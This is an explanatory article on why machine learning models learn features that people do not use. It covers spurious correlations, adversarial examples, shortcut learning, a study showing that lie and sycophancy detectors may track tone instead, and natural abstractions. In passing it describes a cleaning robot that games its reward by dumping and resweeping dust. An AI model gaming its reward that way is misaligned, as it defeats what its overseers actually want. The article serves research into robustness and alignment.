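# Can machine learning models be taught human-aligned features, and what would that do for human preferences?

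## What is a feature, and when is it human-aligned?

Machine learning models learn from examples. To build an image classifier, engineers collect photographs, label each one with the right category, and run an automatic procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The engineers choose the examples and the procedure, but not which patterns in the photographs the model uses, and those patterns can differ from the ones a person would use. Researchers working on human-aligned features study that difference and look for ways to reduce it.

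*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs come from green pastures and most of the camel photographs from deserts. The network does well on its training pictures but fails on easy photographs of cows on a sandy beach, because it in effect labels green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported a similar failure in a real system, a commercial image labeller. The labeller gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for cows in an alpine pasture. For one picture of cows by the sea, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", and for another, its most specific label for the animals was "mammal".

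Can a network be trained to rely on the animal rather than the grass? If so, how much closer does that bring it to doing what people want?

### The vocabulary of training

A training example's label is the category attached to it. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are across the examples. Training adjusts the model in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

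A feature is any property of the input that one can compute as a number. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) formally defines it as a function from inputs to real numbers, f: X → ℝ. For example, a feature might take a photograph and return a number for how furry the picture is. The greenness of the background is also a feature, as are the brightness of a single pixel and a vast number of functions that have no description in words. The definition doesn't require that a person be able to see the property or care about it.

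Ilyas and colleagues then treat a two-way classifier as a weighted sum of features. The label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The classifier computes b + Σ w_f · f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant, and it outputs "cow" if the total is positive. They call the average of y · f(x) the feature's usefulness. In their simplest loss, a feature lowers the loss to the extent that this average is positive.

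As an invented example, suppose half the pictures show cows, and greenness is +1 on grass and −1 on sand. If the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures, the usefulness of greenness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A feature for body shape that is correct in 90% of the pictures has a usefulness of 0.80. Weight on greenness therefore lowers the loss faster than the same weight on shape. The formula has no term for the fact that only shape belongs to the animal. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes the cow case similarly, with background colour as an easy signal that barely raises the loss when a model relies on it.

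A deep network computes its own features, layer by layer. The list of numbers that it produces for an image just before the final weighted vote is its representation of that image. (Earlier layers have representations too, but the last one feeds the decision directly.)

A feature's usefulness depends on which pictures one averages over. For cows on a beach, y is always +1 and greenness is always −1, so the feature that helped most in training now always gives the wrong answer. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on a distribution shift, and a link like the one between cows and grass a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues count a correlation as spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. They suggest spotting such correlations by comparing data from different settings. If 80% of the cows stand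 in green pastures in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green varies by country, while the features that make a cow recognisable should stay the same.

Beery and colleagues measured how much a shift can reduce accuracy, using pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from the sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites. When they cropped each picture to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. The error rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at the training sites, so scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between sites.

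"Feature" has another meaning in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for a geometric structure among a model's internal numbers that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model handles that concept. Usage varies within the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in the space of internal numbers and components of circuits among the things called features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects that researchers switch between using the word for an internal part of the model and using it for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The second sense is more useful for comparing models with people, because a person and a network share no neurons but can both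 respond to fur.

A feature that people can name and label, such as wing colour or honesty, is a concept. Barez and colleagues also use "concept" for units of information inside a network that no human vocabulary describes.

### What "human-aligned" can mean

In the tutorial *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Santurkar (2020) asks how the features that networks extract may diverge from those that humans use. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, want robots' representations to reflect what humans care about. For a robot carrying a mug of coffee, their examples are the efficiency of the movement, the angle of the mug and its distance from the user's possessions. These are different standards. Psychologists can measure which features people use, since that is a fact about human judgment, but the features that bear on what people want depend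 on the task, and people can be wrong about which ones they are.

Another standard is endorsement, meaning whether people would, on reflection, accept the feature as a reason for the decision. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals left in their chest X-rays. Anyone can see such a token, but it is hard to imagine a radiologist defending it as a sign of pneumonia.

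In harder cases, a feature can meet one of the three standards and fail another. Suppose a recruiter unknowingly gives better-looking candidates higher ratings. A model that copies those ratings, including the effect of looks, uses a feature that a person uses, but the recruiter might be appalled to learn of it. Now suppose a texture in tumour scans predicts malignancy but is too fine for any radiologist to see. No human judgment uses it, but doctors could still endorse it once someone had explained what it measures and trials had confirmed the link. It also bears directly on what the patient wants. A rule that models may use only the features people already use would exclude it.

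People easily see the color of the wall behind the coffee robot and would consider it when choosing a sofa, though it is irrelevant to carrying coffee. A robot that moves differently past a blue wall has therefore learned a feature that people can see but that isn't human-aligned in any of the three senses.

Endorsement and relevance can also conflict. If customers buy more from good-looking sales staff, then looks are relevant to sales, which the employer wants, but the employer may still refuse to hire based on looks. Conversely, an employer who sincerely believes that handwriting reveals character may endorse it as a feature even though it predicts nothing.

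### Preferences about features, outcomes and records

The sales employer prefers more sales to fewer, but also has a conflicting preference about which features a decision should rest on. A model that maximises sales could satisfy the preference about outcomes and violate the one about features, and we could not detect the violation from how accurately the model predicts sales.

Machine learning researchers also use "preference" to refer to recorded choices. Preference data record which of two outputs or behaviours a person chose, and engineers use these data to fit a reward model, which scores how good an output or behaviour is. The formalism of Bobu and colleagues shows that these records are several steps removed from the person's preference between outcomes.

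In their model, a function r\* assigns a number to every state of the world according to how much the person prefers it. Nobody observes the full state. The person senses part of it and reduces that to a representation φ_H, which keeps what seems to matter for the task. The person judges by a reward function r_H, which is defined on φ_H and only approximates r\*. The robot receives demonstrations, corrections and comparisons based on those judgments. It treats them as evidence about r_H, but fits its estimate of r_H on its own representation, φ_R.

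Suppose the person watches the robot carry the mug along two paths and picks path A because path B passed over a laptop. If φ_R has no feature for distance to the laptop, and path A also happened to be shorter, the fitted reward will favour short paths. The robot learns the wrong objective even though the person chose sincerely and the choice was recorded accurately, because the reason for the choice wasn't recorded. Bobu and colleagues conclude that it is unreasonable to assume that the person's and the robot's representations will align on their own in real-world settings, and they propose a formal measure of how well the two fit. The choice itself can also be misleading if the person never noticed the laptop.

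### Encoding a feature, relying on it, and serving a purpose

A network can hold information about a feature without using it much in its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, all but 240 of 4,795.

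The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the network's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handles worst. Networks trained on the standard version scored 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, the same networks scored 93.7%. They also trained networks on data with no mismatched pictures. These scored only 38.4% on the ordinary test pictures but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on grey-background birds from the start scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%.

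So the networks had encoded the bird nearly as well as they could have, but still relied heavily on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a class is roughly the score it would give the background alone plus the score it would give the bird alone. When the background and the bird indicate different classes, the larger score determines the prediction. A network can therefore rely on a feature more or less heavily, and how heavily it does can change while its representation stays the same.

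These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned their bird features there. The same paper also has an experiment without pretraining. Each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to classify below, and the top digit predicted the label perfectly in training. On test images whose halves did not match, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A simple classifier fitted to their representations could still identify what the lower half showed with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. So networks often encode features they don't rely on, but a simple enough shortcut can keep them from encoding a complex feature well. The reverse effect seems weaker. In the experiments of *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks kept spurious features in their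 representations even after they had learned the intended feature well.

The simple classifier in that experiment is an example of a probe, a small model that researchers train to read some property off a network's internal numbers. Probes are easy to train and popular, but people often read too much into them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it. Using a method called amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed a property from the representation and checked whether the network's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the property mattered to the task. *Decodability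 is Not Causality* (2026) also draws on their work to distinguish information that is present from information the network uses.

A model can rely on the right feature and still optimize the wrong objective. Bobu and colleagues give the stock example of a robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects off the floor. It earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dust out and sweeping it up again. Dust is a feature that people notice, would endorse, and care about when they want a clean floor, and the robot relies on it completely. Bobu and colleagues blame the representation, which leaves out features such as whether the robot adds dust and whether it covers the whole house. That seems partly right, but a robot could represent all of these features and still have a reward that weighs them badly. Having the complete set of features therefore makes the right objective possible but doesn't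 guarantee it.

### The odd-one-out task

To compare a network's features with the ones people use, researchers need to measure the features people use. They can do this with the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Over many triplets, the choices show which properties people sort by. Asking people to list their features works poorly, because much of what guides a judgment is hard to put into words.

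The main collection covers 1,854 kinds of object. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 participants in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. They fitted a model with 66 dimensions to the judgments. Many of the dimensions are easy to interpret, such as colourful or animal-related, although one of the researchers named them by eye.

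A network can take the same test without extra training. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) feed it the three images and compare its representations of them in pairs, using cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The image outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one, and guessing would give 33%.

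The task captures one sort of judgment, the sort people make with no purpose beyond answering. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) revisits the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that human similarity judgments shift with context and are not even symmetric. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky replied, in effect, that distances in a fixed space can fit these judgments well if each context gets its own weights. In Hebart and colleagues' task, the third picture supplies a context for comparing the other two, and they rely on these contexts averaging out over a broad set of objects. This gives a reasonable picture of general-purpose similarity, but not the weights that a radiologist or a recruiter applies at work.

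No network can score 100%, because people disagree about which object is the odd one out. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but opinions split over a knife, a table and a candelabra. The noise ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach given this disagreement. To estimate it, researchers show the same triplets to many people, find the share who gave the most common answer to each triplet, and average those shares. If 24 of 25 people agree on one triplet and 12 of 25 on another, the ceiling for the pair is 72%, because a model can do no better than always give the most common answer. Hebart and colleagues point out that this method slightly overestimates the ceiling. Even if people answered at random, the most common answer would get a little more than a third of the votes.

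For the object pictures, the published ceilings lie between 67% and 69%. Muttenthaler and colleagues use 67.22%, which comes from 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. A network that scores 50% is about halfway between guessing and that ceiling. The 66-dimension model, which was fitted directly to human choices, reaches 64%.

Hebart and colleagues also showed some participants the same triplets twice, and the ceiling rose to 86%. The repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets apart, so memory probably inflated the figure. Even allowing for that, people agree with themselves far more than with each other, and much of the disagreement between them must reflect lasting individual differences. A network that reached the 67% ceiling would have matched the majority but could still fall short of matching any particular person.

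## Why do trained models use features that people do not?

Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people use it. Ilyas and colleagues used this to explain why image classifiers get adversarial examples wrong, which are pictures that a network classified correctly until someone changed their pixels too slightly for people to notice.

Earlier explanations mostly treated these errors as aberrations caused by chance patterns in a limited training set or by the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of them occur because the network relies on patterns that people can't see but that predict the label, even in new pictures. A person recognises a dog by its tail and ears, but an invisible pattern lowers the training loss just as much if it correlates equally well with the label "dog".

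### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions build on the measure of usefulness introduced earlier, with every feature rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature f is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the most damaging change that an adversary may make to each picture:

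E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Here δ is a change to the picture x, and Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with a ρ clearly above zero but isn't robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an adversary can make it indicate the wrong class.

Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Researchers often allow any change up to some size ε, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. A change of size 0.25, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

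An invented example shows how such a small change can reverse a feature. Suppose dog pictures deviate from the average by 0.002 at each of the 3,072 positions, up at some and down at others in a fixed pattern, and cat pictures deviate by 0.002 the opposite way. Nobody could see this difference, but if the other variation in the pictures largely cancels out, a feature that averages over all the positions can tell dogs from cats quite well. An adversary who may shift each number by 0.0045 can turn a deviation of +0.002 into −0.0025, so that the feature indicates "cat".

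In the simplest loss, −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))], only a feature's usefulness counts. The formula contains no δ, so a robust and a non-robust feature with the same usefulness are interchangeable. (Adversarial training, a method for a later section, uses a loss that does contain δ.)

Robust features can also differ from the ones people use. The grass behind the cow is a robust feature, since no imperceptible change turns a pasture into a beach. The definitions pick out features that changes too small for people to see can destroy, but this fragility is only one way a network's features can differ from ours. In a set of comments on the paper published in the journal *Distill*, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed that networks can learn to classify pictures from their finest detail alone, which looks meaningless to people. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who wrote the paper, agreed in *Discussion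 and Author Responses* (2019) that small pixel changes are a very small part of what models should withstand.

### When the invisible feature predicts better

Suppose two classes are equally common, a visible feature matches the label in 90% of pictures, and an invisible one matches it in 95%. Suppose also that the two features err independently within each class. The best classifier weights each feature by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right. The visible feature gets a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and the invisible one ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. As before, the classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum.

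The invisible feature has the larger weight, so the classifier's answer always matches it, even when the two features disagree. The visible feature affects only how confident the classifier should be. The features agree on 86% of pictures, and their shared answer is right 99.4% of the time. On the other 14%, the invisible feature is right about 68% of the time.

The classifier scores 95% on ordinary pictures, but 5% if an adversary reverses the invisible feature in every picture. A classifier that uses only the visible feature scores 90% in both cases. Someone who measures accuracy only on ordinary pictures would choose the first classifier.

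This is an extreme case, because one feature decides everything. If we add a second visible feature that is independently right 90% of the time, the two visible features together outweigh the invisible one (4.39 against 2.94). The best classifier then scores 98.1% on ordinary pictures and 81.9% after the reversal, so having more visible features limits the damage. A classifier that used only the two visible features would be unaffected by the reversal, but it would score only 90% on ordinary pictures.

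In most of this research, an adversary alters images so that their non-robust features mislead the network. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether these features can also mislead networks on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

### Removing the invisible features from a dataset

The example assumes that invisible, predictive features exist. To find out whether real datasets contain them, Ilyas and colleagues built altered training sets, trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested the networks on unaltered pictures.

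For the "robustified" set, they began with a network that adversarial training had made resistant to small changes. For each training picture x, they picked another picture at random from the set and adjusted its pixels step by step until the resistant network represented it in nearly the same way as x. They then gave the adjusted picture the label of x. Features that the resistant network uses should therefore still predict the label. Other features should mostly come from the random starting picture, which has no connection with the label.

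A network trained in the ordinary way on the original CIFAR-10 pictures scored 95.3% on the test set, but only 4.5% when an adversary could make changes of size 0.25. A network trained the same way on the robustified set scored 85.4% on normal test pictures and 48.2% under the same attack. Only the training pictures differed, so they must account for the improvement. But they don't account for all of the resistant network's robustness, since it scored 82.5% under that attack. With changes of size 0.5, it scored 70.9%, while the network trained on the robustified set scored 21.9%.

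As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the resistant one. The pictures it produced tended to look like the random starting pictures, so the labels seemed wrong to people. A network trained on these pictures and labels still scored 87.7% on normal test pictures, but only 0.8% under attack.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

For their other construction, which needs no random starting picture, they took each training picture, chose a target class, and changed the picture slightly (by at most 0.5 in size for CIFAR-10) so that an ordinary network put it in that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class. A person looking at the new training set sees, for example, a bird labelled "cat".

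In one version they chose the target at random for each picture. In another they followed a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all birds became "cat". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals. New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracy on normal test pictures with the correct labels:

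| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result for fixed wrong labels is the most informative, because in that set everything a person can see in a bird picture predicts "cat". A network that learned from visible features would therefore call real birds cats. Ilyas and colleagues checked for this by also scoring the CIFAR-10 network against the shifted labels. It matched the shifted label on 16.2% of test pictures and the true label on 43.7%. So it had learned more from the tiny changes than from the visible features, even though both predicted its training labels.

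Making the changes with the resistant network instead reversed the pattern, giving 65.5% on shifted labels and 5.8% on true ones. That fits the explanation, because changes aimed at a network that ignores non-robust features should contain few of those features. The original result also held on different test pictures, with the network from the fixed-label set scoring 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected.

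The account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data probably pick up similar invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label set and found that the designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Are adversarial examples sometimes just bugs?

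Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The standard attack changes a picture step by step in the direction that most increases the network's score for the target class. These changes may add real signs of the class, such as a bluer background for an aeroplane. Nakkiran's attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while also pushing ten other networks, trained on the same task from different random starting points, to keep giving the right answer.

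His attack succeeded on the targeted network 99.3% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with his own examples. The new network scored 2.8% on the true labels and 70.8% on the shifted ones. It had learned to call birds "cat", which is what a person would have learned from the same pictures.

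Nakkiran also gave a toy case in which the data contain no delicate features to exploit. The pictures are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training pictures, wrong labels included, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, since stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

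Engstrom and colleagues replied that adversarial examples can be bugs, and that they had claimed only that some come from useful features, so fixing the bugs won't remove the vulnerability. This seems right, and Nakkiran accepts that both kinds exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates "adversarial bugs" from examples that use non-robust features.

But Nakkiran's figures qualify the idea that networks favour invisible features. When he ran the fixed-label experiment with the standard attack and a limit of 8/255 on the change to each number, the new network matched the shifted labels on 40.4% of test pictures and the true ones on 23.7%, so the visible features had more influence. His changes were much larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result evidently depends on how one makes the pictures.

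Nakkiran also thinks the formal definition is empty, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the real data. Gabriel Goh, another commentator, gave an example in which adding a fragile, useless feature to a robust, useful one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this. They answer that their experiments rule it out, because an attack on such a feature would flip only its useless part, and a network trained on the attacked images wouldn't do well on normal ones. The evidence for useful invisible features therefore comes from the experiments, not the definitions.

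In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition. Superposition and non-robust features may be compatible explanations. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent. On synthetic data with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those.

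### What do the altered pictures contain?

Even if the altered pictures teach something useful, it might not be invisible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the small changes contained faint traces of visible ones. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by at most 0.1. The attack can't give a dog the feature value of a cat. But if the labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with them, and moving it by 0.1 towards each picture's target creates a weak correlation that a network could amplify.

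Goh tested this with ten provably robust features. A simple classifier trained on only these features from the random-label set scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. So visible features could account for a fair part of the 63.3% in the table, and perhaps more, since Goh's features were very simple. On the fixed-label set, the same method scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the fixed-label set specifically to exclude such leakage, because its visible features point to the wrong class. Goh agrees that the fixed-label result is better supported.

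Eric Wallace suggested that the new network may merely copy the old one through the labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but don't see it as an objection. If the old network links green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", the new network can learn the same link from that wrong label. It can then do better than chance on real frogs, but only because green backgrounds do help to predict them.

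The features may also be more like the ones people use than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, point out that non-robust features could be either quirks of a dataset that have nothing to do with the animal or small pieces of what people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To tell the two apart, they trained networks on the mislabelled sets, where mainly non-robust features are useful, and tested them on robustified pictures, where only robust features should be useful. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing.

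On nine groups of animals, networks from the fixed-label set scored between 21.8% and 24.4% on the pictures made with resistant networks, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Springer and colleagues argue that even small margins matter, because the visible features in this training set should push accuracy below chance. Their conclusion depends on the robustified pictures being free of non-robust features, which the procedure only approximates. Still, some "invisible" features could plausibly be parts of an animal that a person sees but cannot use separately.

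Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether features that are useful under only one training method should count as real features. They point out that a network can learn to rely on a meaningless mark if someone stamps it on every training picture of one class. They argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels, such as those trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, remove noise from it, or recognise two altered copies of it as the same picture.

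Li and colleagues trained networks by these methods and by ordinary labelled training, on sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and fitted a simple classifier to each representation. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on normal pictures, and took the worst result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. They also used a stronger, more varied set of attacks on networks trained on robustified pictures. Accuracy fell to 12.4% in one case, so the robustness a network gets from the data alone is weaker than the original figures suggest.

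Their results show that which invisible features a network finds depends a lot on how it is trained. In their tests, adversarial examples transferred easily between network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods. The results don't refute the claim that classifiers trained on labels use invisible features, since those features still worked well under labelled training. Whether to call these features unreal is partly a choice of words, and a hospital that uses such a classifier is affected by whatever features it relies on.

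The hospital case is plausible, because *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images. A feature that people can't see in these images could be a real sign of disease or a trace of the scanner, and accuracy on similar images wouldn't show which.

### Why some features win over equally good ones

Usefulness only partly explains which features a network uses, because many features may be equally useful and a network won't rely on them all equally. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't the one its designers intended. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how well it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers varied the two separately in artificial data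 and found that a network can rely on a more available feature even when another is more predictive.

They also proved that a network with one hidden layer and a common type of nonlinear unit inevitably has some bias towards shortcuts, while its linear counterpart has none. Common vision networks also relied on incidental features in natural pictures more than the statistics justified. In the worked example above, the best classifier followed the invisible feature because that feature was accurate more often. A real network might follow a less accurate feature if it is easier to extract.

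A shortcut's availability is hard to separate in practice from how closely the shortcut tracks the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut tracked the label and found that measured availability was higher when the match was closer. The NTK in the title is the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks learn.

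### Feature strength in language models

A language model can learn an unintended feature that any reader would notice. Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates computer code from prose, but all the code in the training set comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English. The language and the presence of code then both predict the label perfectly. In an August 2026 study, a language model fine-tuned on such passages then classified Spanish prose and code with English text by language.

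The study ran the same test on 37 features, each with two values. Some concern style, such as formal or casual wording. Others concern content, such as whether the passage contains a lie, or whether a reply is sycophantic, meaning it goes along with a user's false claim. The rest include mechanical marks such as capital letters or a random string of characters. Each pair of features has four combinations of values. The study trained models on two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose, and tested them on the other two. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 allowed valid test sets. Each of these could be trained in two ways, depending on which values went together, for a total of 1,326 contests.

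One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that they had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics, so the topic didn't help predict the label. The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion adjustable numbers. The author fine-tuned the whole model to answer X or Y and, separately, trained probes on the model's internal numbers, averaged over each passage. The margin of each contest was the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other on the test passages, in the same unit as the weights in the worked example.

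These margins behaved much like chess results under the Elo system, in which each player has one rating and the difference between two ratings predicts the outcome. The author gave each feature a single number, its strength, and predicted each margin as the difference between two strengths. When the author left a pair out and refitted the strengths, the feature with the higher strength won that pair in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Both features always predicted the training labels perfectly, so strength must reflect something other than predictivity, and it seems close to availability.

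For probes, one number per feature is enough to predict which of two features the probe will follow. Suppose a passage's averaged internal numbers equal a baseline plus a vector a if the first feature is present, or minus a if it is absent, and likewise plus or minus a vector b for the second feature. The two training classes then have averages of baseline + a + b and baseline − a − b, and a simple probe scores passages along the direction a + b. A test passage with only the first feature sits at a − b from the baseline, so its score is (a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|². Each feature contributes only the squared length of its vector, and the probe follows whichever feature moves the internal numbers more. Fine-tuning is less simple, and the feature rankings from probes and fine-tuning agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

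The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training set linked lying with an emotional tone and truthfulness with a flat one. The classifier then grouped a flatly written passage with the truthful ones at odds of roughly 270 to 1, even though every sentence in it was false, including one that attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. A lie detector trained on examples that also differ in tone may therefore detect tone instead. In a larger model of the same family, with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all these safety-related features, though only harmfulness gained a lot.

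An automated research system and coding assistants did most of the work on the study, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at around 80%. The author's main worry is that the passages were machine-written. The ranking also held in several other models, so it is less likely to be an accident of one model, but those tests used the same sort of passages and so can't resolve that worry.

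If a model tends to follow the stronger feature, telling it which one to use might help. With fine-tuning, adding a description of the intended feature to the prompt, along with an instruction to ignore everything else about the text, moved the model towards that feature in the large majority of cases. In the 27-billion-parameter model, this worked even for lying. However, the model followed some already very strong features less when the prompt named them. The instruction barely affected the probe results, so it changed the fine-tuned model's answers without much changing how the model represented the passage.

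Another remedy is to break the link between the two features in the training data. The author added one of the two missing combinations of features, with labels that followed the weaker, intended feature, and tested the model on the other. This moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, and the model got the remaining combination right in 69% of cases. The method failed systematically when the gap in strength between the features was large, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

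## Do human-like features appear without being taught?

Most of the classifiers in the last section learned one narrow task, such as sorting small photographs into ten classes. A system that has to predict many different things about the world may learn fewer features peculiar to itself. Two hypotheses predict that such systems will represent the world in similar ways. One of the hypotheses adds that people represent it that way too, in which case general training would produce some human-like features by itself.

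### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary of work by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction is a short summary of something complicated. The hypothesis has three parts:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. To predict what a gearbox does, one needs the angle of each gear but not the positions of its atoms.
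2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of learners, including neural networks, find and use approximately the same summaries.

Only observation can settle the first two, but the third is partly a mathematical question. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observations with a hidden quantity, called a latent variable, and the two may use different ones. When can Alice be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses? Her latent Λ has to meet two conditions:

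- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Given Λ, neither observation says anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation alone reveals Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in the other.

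The result follows because Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so it contains everything the two observations have in common. Alice can read her latent from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent determines it. No weaker condition would do, because Bob may use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's latent must be determined by whichever he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

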